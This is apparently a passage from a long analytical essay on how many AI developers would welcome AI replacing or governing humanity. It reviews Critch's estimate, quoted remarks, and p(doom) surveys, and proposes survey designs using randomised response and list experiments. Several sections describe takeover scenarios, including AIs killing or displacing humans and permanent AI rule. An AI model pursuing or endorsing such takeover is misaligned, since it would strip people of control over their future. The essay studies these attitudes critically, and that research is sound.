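But the definition assumes that people would gladly prefer to be governed by the AI. It leaves open the harder questions, on which people disagree: whether such an AI is possible, who gets to decide that it has arrived, and what happens to those who say no. A founder who sincerely believed that his company's model was worthy could use the same words to justify a takeover that most people would hate.

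Faggella held his event in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, and the guests included AI researchers, philosophers and technologists. He doesn't work for a frontier lab, but according to Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun counts belief in a worthy successor among the motives of people building frontier AI.

Someone can attend one of Faggella's events without being a successionist, so a lab employee's name on a guest list would show only that they were interested in the question. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, where former congressman Brad Carson told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has had Sutton as a guest in a series on the same theme, but its other guests include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known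 scientists warning that AI could end humanity.

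## Estimates of how many AI developers would welcome replacement

Nobody appears to have published a survey on whether lab employees, or AI researchers in general, would welcome AI replacing humanity, though a small, little-noticed poll may exist. The closest published survey item is probably Field's statement that some AIs may be moral patients, but agreeing with it doesn't imply favouring replacement.

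The estimates are impressions formed by people who talk to AI developers, and most don't include a number. The main exception comes from Andrew Critch, a mathematician who runs an AI start-up and works about one day a week at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

### Critch's 1% to 10%

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) writes that he has met a surprising number of people who seem okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers feel this way, and maybe as many as 10%. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in the field, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

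He doesn't report how many of these people held the view or how many worked at a frontier lab. If he talked to 300 people, his range would mean that between three and 30 of them held it. A random sample of that size would give a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points for a view that 5% hold. But his colleagues aren't a random sample of AI developers, and he seems to be summarizing many conversations from memory.

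According to his profile, Critch used to be a research fellow at MIRI and volunteers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he probably has more colleagues who think about human extinction than a typical engineer does. This could make his estimate too high or too low. People who think about humanity's distant future may be more likely to reach unusual conclusions about it, but many of those he knows have made a career of preventing extinction and are unlikely to be okay with it.

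His wording is also broader than "welcome". Critch defines successionism as foreseeing that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that, and he lists six attitudes that can make someone a successionist. Two of them, egoism and shortsightedness, involve no opinion about whether AI deserves to replace humanity. He compares people with these attitudes to tobacco companies and to oil executives who ignore global warming. His definition therefore includes developers who wouldn't welcome extinction but would continue their work despite the prospect of it.

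A third attitude is misanthropy, the wish to punish humanity for what it has done to other species and cultures. The remaining three are closer to the usual meaning of successionism. Some transhumanists would sacrifice humanity for a posthuman future, and some people think of AIs as humanity's children and accept that they will replace us. Critch says he has met people with each of these views. He also thinks that some people in romantic relationships with AIs could come to find such a sacrifice beautiful.

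So some of the developers in his 1–10% may not think replacement would be good. But the range also leaves out anyone who would happily let AI govern as long as humans survive, so it doesn't measure how many people would welcome an AI takeover in general.

Critch's own forecast depends partly on this estimate. He gives an 85% chance that humanity won't survive the development of AI. Of this, 35 points come from losing control of one of the first AGI systems. The other 50 come from *industrial dehumanization*, in which companies gradually automate so many industries that the economy no longer needs people. In a reply to a reader, he attributes this second kind of extinction to successionism, and he expects it partly because he has met so many people who seem okay with extinction. He also hopes his healthcare company will help keep the economy serving humans. If almost nobody in AI were a successionist,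 both his forecast and his business plan would lose some support, so he isn't a neutral observer, though he may still be right.

A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten mentions "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who would find it acceptable for AGI to supplant humanity, but doesn't say where the figure comes from. It overlaps with Critch's range, but he may not be the source.

### Lanier's small number of influential people

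Jaron Lanier, the virtual-reality pioneer, wrote in the New Yorker about a "crazy" idea he kept hearing at AI conferences, that having children makes people excessively committed to the human species. He told David A. Price that such sentiments were staples of conversation among AI researchers at dinners and parties. Lanier gives no percentage in Slashdot's excerpt from Price's essay, but he says "the number of people who hold that belief is small" and that they are nonetheless "positioned in stations of great influence".

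He meant the belief that people are wrong to favour humans over AI and that we should "get out of the way". This could mean dying out, or letting AI make the important decisions while humans live on. Price understood it as the belief that consciousness in the universe will be superior if AIs supplant us, which suggests dying out.

Lanier didn't say what the number is small compared with, so he could mean ten people or a thousand. He is a researcher at Microsoft but doesn't speak for the company, and his impression comes from people he happens to meet at conferences and social events. An idea can also come up often without many people believing it, because outrageous ideas are fun to discuss. Landymore blurs this difference by writing that, according to Lanier, "many AI researchers" complain about people's commitment to their species, before quoting him on how few hold the belief.

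The second half of Lanier's statement, about people in influential positions, may matter more than the first. If two of the ten most senior people at a lab wanted AI to replace humanity, that could have a bigger effect than if 200 junior employees did. A survey that counted every employee equally would not reflect this difference. But Slashdot's excerpt doesn't name the influential people, so readers can't check whether they exist or what they think.

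The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar claim to a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose proceedings appear on openparliament.ca. He said that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity because they view it as the natural next step in evolution. He gave no number either, but he pointed to "many public comments to this effect" from the industry.

### Guest lists and public remarks

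Public comments can be checked, and so, in principle, can attendance at events. Sigal Samuel of Vox attended Daniel Faggella's symposium on the worthy successor in New York in September 2025. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of her article, reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there but doesn't give a number.

Faggella told Brad Carson, the former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool, that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella was right about the audience, that is unsurprising, because he chose whom to invite and promotes the idea of a successor himself. He also described the room as an exception. Even if every lab employee there agreed with him, they would be a tiny fraction of the roughly 26,000 people whom LinkedIn listed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind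 in July 2026.

Samuel nevertheless writes that successionism isn't a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Some of her evidence is about *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a movement founded in 2022 whose members want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and Sam Altman once told Verdon in a post, "you cannot outaccelerate me".

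Neither man was saying that AI should replace humanity, and counting people like them as successionists would greatly exaggerate the total. Someone may put "e/acc" in a profile because they dislike regulation or want cheaper energy, and Altman's post reads like friendly boasting.

A remark about replacement can be hard to classify. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over control to it. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that superintelligence should replace our species. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines.

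Yet in April of the same year Musk had testified that he called Larry Page insane for being relaxed about AI wiping out humanity. He may have changed his mind, or he may hope that superintelligence will spread through space and take humans along. Anyone counting successionists by their public remarks would have to decide which of Musk's remarks to use.

An employee at one of the big labs expressed a more common kind of ambivalence to the writer Ruxandra Teslo. According to Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, he expects a superintelligent and hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought it much better than everyone dying, his greatest fear. Teslo adds that many people see such a handover as one of the better outcomes, but she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks.

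Whether an outcome is "one of the better ones" depends on the alternatives. If the only other possibility is that everyone dies, almost anyone would choose a benevolent AI ruler, including people who would otherwise be horrified by one. It would be easy to miscount this employee as welcoming an AI takeover when he is resigned to one.

### Why p(doom) surveys can't answer the question

Three people mentioned above think humans will probably lose control of the future, but only one of them, Richard Sutton, is a successionist. He thinks succession is inevitable and is positive about it. Critch gives an 85% chance of extinction by 2050 and works to lower that chance. Teslo's lab employee expects permanent rule by AI and wishes there were another option. All three might give a high number if surveyed about the likelihood of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

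Respondents who give a high number may not even want to do anything about the danger. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* notes that people who expect an extremely bad outcome don't necessarily support safety research, since they may think the situation is hopeless.

Comparing answers to two different questions may not reliably identify successionists. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment (47%) than to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome (38%). Perhaps some people expect disempowerment but don't mind it. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* similarly suggested that seemingly contradictory answers would be consistent if some people believe severe disempowerment is good, but then admitted to having misread which questions were under discussion.

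The explanation is logically possible, but the gap doesn't measure successionism, because the two questions also differed in format and wording.

The gap could also leave out real successionists. The full question, given in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, is about the impact of advanced AI "on humanity", so even someone who would welcome human extinction could truthfully answer "extremely bad".

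### How the description changes the answer

Answers to a direct question about replacement would also be hard to interpret, because people's judgments of extinction depend a lot on how the question describes it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with samples of the British and American public and British students. Participants compared a catastrophe that killed everyone with one that killed most people but allowed humanity to recover.

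Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with the catastrophe that left survivors. More of them found it uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences, or told them that the survivors' descendants would build a utopia. This is probably because people otherwise focus on the immediate deaths, which are terrible in both cases. The experiments weren't about AI successors, but a similar effect seems likely in questions about them, since the successors are a long-term consequence.

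*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, uses two stories to show how much can depend on what the successors are like. In the optimistic story, AIs live peacefully beside humans for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they make art, argue about politics and remember us fondly. Humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robot lovers to each other. In the pessimistic story, an AI with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

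Alexander could call a future between these two stories "basically fine" or "catastrophic", depending on which it resembled more, even though humans may be gone at the end of both. He cares whether the AIs are conscious, whether they are separate individuals or something like a hive mind, and whether they are curious about anything beyond their goals. If a survey asked only "Would it be bad if AI replaced humanity?", two respondents who agreed about both stories could give opposite answers because one pictured the first story and the other pictured the second.

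Alexander also cares whether AIs would replace us by force, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to do so. He imagines a fleet of conscious, highly advanced aliens on its way to kill us and take Earth's resources, and he bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. The aliens might be superior to us in every way that successionists value, so the objection to them can't be that they are inferior.

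A question about replacement by AI would also miss people who want humans to turn into something else. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term “AI successionism” hides a larger group who want transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers, to replace our biological species. Many of them reject replacement by AI. Torres calls them pro-extinctionists, but they would presumably reply that they are trying to survive.

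A question about extinction alone would have the opposite problem: it would include people who have no interest in AI successors. One reader of Alexander's post commented that humans are a force for bad in the world and should consider making themselves extinct, and said this "feels like the default view in a lot of my social circle".

### A question that would separate the meanings

A better survey could describe several futures and have respondents judge each one. It might begin like this: "Please ignore how likely these futures are. Compare each one with a future in which humans survive, stay in charge and use AI as a tool. Would it be much worse, somewhat worse, about as good, somewhat better or much better?" Respondents could also choose "I can't say". The list might contain seven futures:

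| | Future |
|---|---|
| A | AI systems govern. Everyone lives well, and people can take back power whenever they want. |
| B | AI systems govern. Everyone lives well, but people can never take back power. |
| C | People choose to merge with machines, until there are no unmodified humans left. |
| D | People choose to have fewer children, until there are no humans left. AIs with rich inner lives carry on civilisation. |
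| E | AIs kill or displace humans against their will, until there are no humans left. AIs with rich inner lives carry on civilisation. |
| F | People choose to have fewer children, until there are no humans left. AIs that feel nothing carry on civilisation. |
| G | People choose to have fewer children, until there are no humans left. No AIs carry on civilisation. |

The fixed comparison accounts for people like Teslo's lab employee, who prefers B to everyone dying but would probably rate it worse than a future in which humans stay in charge. Joel, the imaginary engineer who thinks more capable minds have a better claim to the future, might rate both B and D as better than that future.

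Several pairs of futures differ in only one respect, so comparing a respondent's answers to each pair can show what they care about. Someone who accepts A but not B objects to losing power permanently. Someone who accepts D but not E objects to force, and someone who accepts D but not F cares whether the successors are conscious. A person who likes G as much as D doesn't care whether AIs come next, and so isn't a successionist.

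Respondents have to assume in D and E that the AIs have inner lives, although nobody knows how to verify this. A researcher who rates D as "much better" is therefore not endorsing a handover to any system that a lab has built. The survey could test this by asking how sure respondents would need to be that the AIs were conscious before accepting D in practice.

Approving of a future is also different from being willing to cause it. A follow-up question could be: "Which of these futures, if any, would you help to bring about even if most people alive objected?" This is closer to the concern of Critch, who wrote about developers being okay with *causing* extinction. The answers might differ a lot from the ratings, because someone can think D would be wonderful and still believe that no company has the right to impose it.

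The survey should report the result for each future separately and not add them up. Suppose 60% of a lab's employees rated A as at least as good as humans staying in charge, and 2% said the same of E. A newspaper could truthfully report either that most of the lab's staff would be happy with AI rule or that almost none would accept AI killing people to take over. The 2% would need especially careful checking, because a few careless answers can make up much of such a small share.

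## How far nonresponse, wording and concealment could move the figures

Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff between 9 and 12 August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. LinkedIn had listed 5,567 people at Anthropic two weeks earlier, so about 24% of the staff may have answered. Of those polled, 91% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the US adults whom the polling company Morning Consult surveyed that month. The results that NDTV reports are about capabilities and jobs, and none concern extinction or AI replacing humanity.

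On those two subjects there is only weaker evidence, which the table sets beside Anthropic's poll.

| Case and population | Answers | Response rate | Question | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: authors at six AI venues | 1,321 | 15% | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%; 47% said 10% or more | No separate figures for frontier labs |
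| AI Impacts, December 2024: authors at the same venues | 1,489 | 10%, or 8% after exclusions | Same, in three versions | Median 10%; 51% said 10% or more | Probably too few frontier researchers |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024: authors of AI preprints | 3,718 | 7.6% | Greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk | Only one worry allowed |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022: language researchers | 327 | 5% | Is an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed | Predates ChatGPT |
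| Cybernews, 2026: AI researchers (Playtech) | 103 | Not reported | Long-run effect of AI on humanity | 9.7% expect it to be extremely negative | Small; unknown number of invitations |
| Bensinger, 2021: long-term safety researchers | 44 | About 38% | Chance of a drastic loss because AI doesn't do what its deployers intend | Median 30% | Few lab staff, all in one specialty |
| Gladstone AI, report of 2024: lab contacts | 5–10 | Not reported | Chance of global, irreversible effects during 2024 | 4–20% | Tiny; covers one year |
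| Field and colleagues, 2025: researchers, 7 of them at frontier labs | 25 | 14% | Risks of automating AI research | 20 called it one of the most severe risks | Interviewers sought out people who knew the subject |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026: prospective attendees | 59 | Not reported | Chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25% | Organisers invited people who already worked on the risk |
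| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026: lab employees | 1,134 | About 4% of staff at three labs | Support for tools to pace AI development | All signed | No record of why others didn't |
| Palisade Research, 2026: current and former lab staff (Smartmania) | 12 released | Not reported | Open interviews | Estimates from "at least 10%" to about 50% | Palisade used its own contacts |
| Anthropic's poll, 2026: its own staff (NDTV) | 1,334 | Perhaps 24% | Future capabilities and jobs | 91% expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Reported results omit extinction |
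| Critch, 2024: AI developers he has met | Hundreds of conversations | None | Who seems okay with causing extinction? | 1–10% | One man's impression |

The response rates are not quite comparable, because AI Impacts counts people who answered at least one question, while the team at University College London (UCL) counts everyone who started the survey. Only 3.7% of the people the UCL team invited answered the question about their greatest worry.

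### Nonresponse

Suppose a lab sends all its employees a questionnaire, 10% answer, and half of those say they fear extinction. These numbers are invented, but a 10% response rate is typical of the large surveys.

Call the response rate *r*, the share of respondents who agree *p*, and the share of the whole staff who agree *t*. The people who answered and agreed make up *rp* of the staff. The people who didn't answer make up 1 − *r*, and anything from none to all of them might agree. So

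*rp* ≤ *t* ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.50, the true share at the invented lab could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. At a response rate of 90%, that range would shrink to 45–55%. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, and 47% of those who got the general question put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Among everyone the team could reach, the share might be as low as 7% or as high as 92%.

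When only 10% of people respond to a survey, any conclusion narrower than these ranges depends on an assumption about the people who didn't reply. The ends of the ranges are implausible because they require all of those people to hold the same opinion.

A more useful assumption is that people who agree are *k* times as likely to answer as people who don't. If those who disagree answer at a rate *a*, those who agree answer at a rate *ka*. The "yes" answers then make up *kat* of the staff and the "no" answers *a*(1 − *t*), so the share of respondents who say yes is

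*p* = *kt* / (*kt* + 1 − *t*)

Solving this for the true share gives

*t* = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

If half the respondents agree and people who agree are twice as likely to answer, the true share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2 × 0.5), or 33%.

Here is what the formula does to three published results. The values of *k* are invented.

| Published result | *k* = ½ | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
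|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% gave at least a 10% chance (AI Impacts, 2024) | 68% | 51% | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| 36% found a catastrophe plausible (language researchers, 2022) | 53% | 36% | 27% | 22% | 16% |
| 3.4% worried most about existential risk (UCL, 2024) | 6.6% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

Readers argued about which column is realistic in the comments on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. One distrusted any survey with a 15% response rate and pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for more than 60%. Another replied that even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, a published 40% would only fall to about 20%, and that a threefold difference was implausibly large. The biggest differences in response between groups such as junior and senior authors were about 1.5 to one, so he thought a published 40% might really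 be 30% or 50%. The formula gives the same answers.

The formula for *t* doesn't include the overall response rate. A survey that 60% of people answer can be just as wrong as one that 10% answer, if worried people are twice as likely to take part in both. In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), Groves and Peytcheva compared 59 studies that had some information about the people who didn't answer. They similarly found that response rates were a poor guide to the size of the error, which often varied more between questions in one survey than between surveys. A high response rate helps mainly by limiting how large the error can get.

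Medians can be much more sensitive to nonresponse than the table suggests. In the 2024 survey, only 51% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and the true share falls to one half when *k* is 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04. If researchers who saw at least a 10% chance were even 5% more likely to respond than the rest, the median for the whole field would be below 10%, and probably 5%.

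The older median of 5% was less sensitive to nonresponse. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. By the same calculation, the median would have been lower with full response only if people who said 5% or more were at least about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest. It would have been higher only if people who said 10% or more were at most about 0.6 times as likely to answer as the rest.

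At a frontier lab, *k* could be larger than in these surveys. An Anthropic employee who gets an email about "progress in AI" in the autumn of 2026 will immediately guess that it concerns extinction, while an academic who gets the same email has little reason to.

### Wording

In 2023, AI Impacts asked random groups of respondents one of three direct questions. The share who answered 10% or more varied by ten percentage points between the groups, which is about as large as the effect of *k* = 1.5. Naming loss of control as the cause raised the mean answer from 16.2% to 19.4%.

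Other changes of wording should make a much bigger difference because they change what respondents are estimating. For example, an engineer might think there is a 10% chance that AI ends humanity by 2100, with the risk spread evenly over the years. If a survey asked her only about the period to the end of 2030, she should answer about 0.6%, but a headline could accurately report either figure as her p(doom).

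Removing disempowerment from the question probably matters too, but the evidence is less clear. In 2022, Karger and colleagues, whose results Grace and colleagues summarise, asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Both figures are below the AI Impacts medians, but the respondents differed as well as the question.

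Surveys can get different results even with the same wording. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 took part. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2%, while AI Impacts got 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Some of the difference seems more likely to come from who answered than from researchers becoming less worried and then more worried again.

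So a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys of this kind isn't worth explaining until somebody has repeated it.

### Small samples

Surveys that reach lab employees tend to be small, so chance can distort the results even if everyone answers honestly. If 10 people in a random sample of 200 say they would welcome AI replacing humanity, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 9%.

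If the true share is *t*, the share in a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*), and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of *t*. The 95% interval therefore contains every value of *t* for which

|*p* − *t*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*)

For *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 200, these values run from about 3% to 9%, a range statisticians call the Wilson interval. The more familiar method puts *p* instead of *t* under the square root, which works badly for rare views. If nobody in a sample of twelve says yes, for example, it gives an interval of zero width, even though twelve interviews can't prove that a view doesn't exist.

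When nobody says yes, the upper limit is simpler to find. If a share *t* of all employees would say yes, the chance that *n* randomly chosen employees all say no is (1 − *t*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *t* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 22% for *n* = 12. So if a reporter talked to twelve randomly chosen employees and none of them wanted AI to replace humanity, more than a fifth of their colleagues might still want it. Palisade released 12 interviews at launch, but its interviewees were not a random sample, so even the 22% limit wouldn't apply to them.

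The Cybernews poll has the same problem, though its sample is slightly larger. According to Playtech, 9.7% of the poll's 103 respondents expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run. That is ten people, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 17%, without accounting for who chose to answer. Karger's study had 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risks, only some of whom were AI experts. The 95% interval around the AI experts' median estimate of 3% ran from 0.49% to 10%.

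Comparing two labs takes more respondents than measuring one. If 5% of staff held a view at one lab and 10% at another, a survey would need about 430 answers from each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test. No published survey has close to 430 answers on either subject that can be attributed to a single lab.

### Careless answers to questions about rare views

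Some people click through questionnaires without reading them. This hardly affects a result near 50%, but it can badly distort an estimate of how many people hold a rare view.

Suppose that 2% of employees really would welcome being replaced by AI, and that 4% of respondents answer carelessly, half of them "yes". Both numbers are invented. The survey will show

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 50% = 3.9%

Slightly more than half of the apparent successionists would be people who weren't paying attention. If the true share were zero, the measured share would still be 2%, which is within Critch's range of 1–10%.

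A longer list of answers doesn't necessarily solve this. The questionnaire about seven futures offers six answers for each, and three of them ("about as good", "somewhat better" and "much better") count as rating the future at least as good as one with humans in charge. Someone who clicks at random therefore has a 50% chance of appearing to approve of AIs killing everyone.

Asking the question twice reduces the error from careless answers. Suppose the survey includes a second version, worded so that a successionist has to disagree with it, and counts only people who give the successionist answer both times. Someone who answers at random will do that one time in four, so careless answers would add 1 percentage point instead of 2, and the result would be about 2.9%. A third version would lower it to about 2.4%, though respondents may get annoyed at being asked the same thing three times.

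Researchers could do even better by asking anyone who says they would accept an AI takeover that killed people to explain why in a text box, since a sincere successionist will usually have something to say.

### Concealment and the list experiment

The calculations so far treat attentive respondents' answers as truthful. But an employee who thinks humanity should make way for AI might deny it, because an honest answer could end their career if it got out. If 5% of employees held this view and half of them denied it, only 2.5% would report it when asked directly.

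Employees could also conceal a lack of worry. At a lab whose chief executive warns about catastrophe, an engineer who finds the whole subject silly may keep quiet about it, and direct questions would then exaggerate how worried the staff are.

A *list experiment* lets people admit to a view without telling anyone that they hold it. The organisers split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees four ordinary statements, for example:

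- I have a doctorate.
- I would take a pay cut to live in another city.
- I read science fiction.
- I have used a rival company's model this week.

People in one group see four statements and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. People in the other group do the same with those four statements and a fifth, "It would be fine if AI replaced humanity."

Because chance decided who went into which group, both should agree with the same number of ordinary statements on average. Any difference comes from the extra one:

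share who hold the view = mean of the five-statement group − mean of the four-statement group

If the averages are 1.95 and 1.90, the estimate is 5%. Someone who answers "two" has revealed almost nothing.

The price is a huge sample, because the answers to the ordinary statements vary a lot and hide the small difference between the groups. A fair standard is that the method should find a 5% view four times in five, which requires a standard error of 5%/2.8, or about 1.8 percentage points. (The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84, the allowance for succeeding 80% of the time.) The standard error of the difference is

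√(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)

where *v* is the variance of the answers in each group and *n* its size. If half of the staff agree with each ordinary statement, and agreeing with one makes people no more likely to agree with another, *v* is about 1 in both groups. The survey then needs about 12,800 respondents. A direct question to people who tell the truth needs about 150.

Lists can be designed so that people who agree with one ordinary statement tend to disagree with another. Their totals then vary less, and halving the variance reduces the number of respondents needed to about 6,600. That is still a quarter of everyone LinkedIn listed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July. With the 1,334 people who answered Anthropic's poll and a variance of 1, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% would mean very little.

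The list also doesn't conceal the views of anyone who agrees with all five statements, because answering "five" reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. It should therefore include a statement almost nobody would agree with. Careless respondents who pick a number at random will average 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. If 4% of respondents do this, they add two percentage points to the estimate, as they would with a direct question.

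### Randomised response

In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed a different method called *randomised response*. In a common later version, each respondent privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one say "no" and those who roll a six say "yes", whatever they think. Everyone else answers truthfully.

A "yes" is then no confession, since the die may have forced it. But the organisers know how many forced answers to expect. If λ is the share of all respondents who say "yes",

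λ = 1/6 + (4/6)*t*

and so

*t* = (λ − 1/6) / (2/3)

Suppose 600 employees take part and 120 say "yes". About 100 of those 120 will have rolled a six. The other 20 come from the roughly 400 people who answered truthfully, so an estimated 5% of employees hold the view. An employer who saw one person's "yes" could conclude only that the person had about a 21% chance of holding the view.

The standard error is √(λ(1 − λ)/*n*) divided by 2/3. To detect a view held by 5% of people as reliably as in the other calculations, the survey needs about 1,130 people. That is more than seven times as many as a direct question needs, but less than a tenth as many as the first list experiment needs. A sample the size of Anthropic's poll would be just large enough.

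This only works if people follow the instructions for their roll, and some don't like saying "yes" to something shocking even when told to. If one in ten of those who roll a six says "no" anyway, the estimate falls from 5% to 2.5%. If one in five does, it falls to zero, and beyond that it becomes negative.

### Do these methods work?

In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016), Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro tested survey methods against a known result. They asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions clearly underestimated the vote against the anti-abortion measure. The indirect methods came closer, and randomised response was among the most accurate.

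*When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments with less encouraging results. Some respondents worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission, and randomized response could produce lower and less accurate estimates than a direct question. Some estimates were negative, as one would expect if respondents disobeyed the instructions.

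*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) analysed 30 years of list experiments and found that concealment typically shifted results by less than ten percentage points, and by almost nothing on some subjects. An error of that size matters less for questions about fear of extinction, because the figures are likely to be well above 10%. It matters more for successionism, because it could completely hide a view held by 5% of respondents.

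Still, I don't think a list experiment would help measure successionism at a single lab. With 1,334 respondents, a direct question would be wrong by 2.5 points if half the successionists lied, while a list experiment would typically be wrong by more than five points through chance alone. Randomised response looks better, with a typical error of about 1.6 points if people follow the instructions. Lab staff think a lot about how systems can leak information, so they may trust a die they rolled themselves more than a promise of anonymity, but they may also just find the method irritating. The organisers should try it on a few dozen of them first.

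### A survey of lab employees that could work

The best sampling frame is a lab's own staff directory. It records people's roles, so the organisers can draw separate samples of technical staff, safety staff and everyone else. But the lab has to hand it over. A lab that doesn't want to share names could draw the sample itself under an outside auditor's supervision, using a random number the auditor supplies.

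The organisers should invite a random sample of, say, 720 people from each of three labs rather than everybody, and put their effort into persuading them to answer. If 60% answer, they get about 430 answers per lab, enough to tell 5% from 10%, and about 1,300 in total, enough for randomised response. If half of respondents say yes, a 60% response rate limits the true share to between 30% and 70%, however the nonrespondents would have answered. At the 24% that Anthropic's poll may have achieved, the range would be 12% to 88%, despite the larger number of answers.

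Reaching 60% would be hard, and paying respondents may not help. When a forum reader suggested paying them $100 each, Grace replied that the team had tried this the year before, and that if anything it lowered the response rate. Lab employees are also much richer than most academics. They might care more about being allowed to answer during working hours and having longer than the four days that Anthropic gave.

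The organisers should also follow up with a random 100 of the people who still haven't answered and ask them a single question. To continue with invented numbers, suppose half of the 60% who answered the original survey fear extinction, as do 21 of the 70 people who answer the follow-up. Then the best estimate for all staff is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30%, or 42%. This assumes that the 30 who never reply resemble the 70 who did, which is a much safer assumption than that 90% of the staff resemble the 10% who answer a survey.

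Reminders make anonymity harder, because the organisers need to know who has answered without knowing what each person said. One solution is to use two organisations, one that holds the names and sends each person a link, and another that collects the answers without names. When respondents finish, they report on a separate page that they are done. Employees should use their own phones, since the employer may monitor work laptops. The published results shouldn't break out any group smaller than about 50 people.

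None of this removes the risk completely. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* includes a plan to survey lab staff about a work stoppage, and says this would probably need approval from an ethics board, which in practice means partnering with a university or research institute. A board would want to know exactly who could connect an answer with a person. If the lab supplies the directory, the organisers don't have to verify employment, but the lab knows whom they may have invited.

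The questions should keep forecasts, policies and values apart. Forecasts of extinction and of permanent disempowerment should be separate questions with the same two deadlines, such as 2030 and 2100. The values questions should use the seven futures, in random order, and a second version of the ones that few people are likely to accept. Half of each sample could answer the most sensitive question directly and half by randomised response. This would show a large gap between the halves but would not measure concealment precisely, since detecting a gap of 2.5 points would take nearly 10,000 people.

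Outsiders will look for bias in the wording, so people who disagree about AI risk should write the questionnaire together. The AI Impacts team and its critics at UCL would make a good pair. They could test the draft by having lab employees think aloud while they answer, as AI Impacts already does with academics. Lab employees won't spend an hour on the survey, so each should see only some of the questions, even though each question will then get fewer answers.

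Independence from the employers is probably the hardest part. A lab that provides the staff directory can refuse to do so again, and a company that sells shares to the public has good reasons to avoid headlines about how many of its engineers expect it to cause human extinction. Before the first invitation goes out, the labs would therefore have to agree that the organisers will publish the results whatever they are, and that no manager will see the answers or change the questions. This would be easier if several labs took part at once, since no company would face the headlines alone. The organisers could also publish results for "Lab A" and "Lab B", though with so few labs, people would probably guess which was which.

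A survey like this would cover American and British offices better than Chinese ones. According to the work-stoppage proposal, researchers at Chinese labs may face government scrutiny as well as trouble at work, and a foreign university's promise of anonymity might not persuade many of them.

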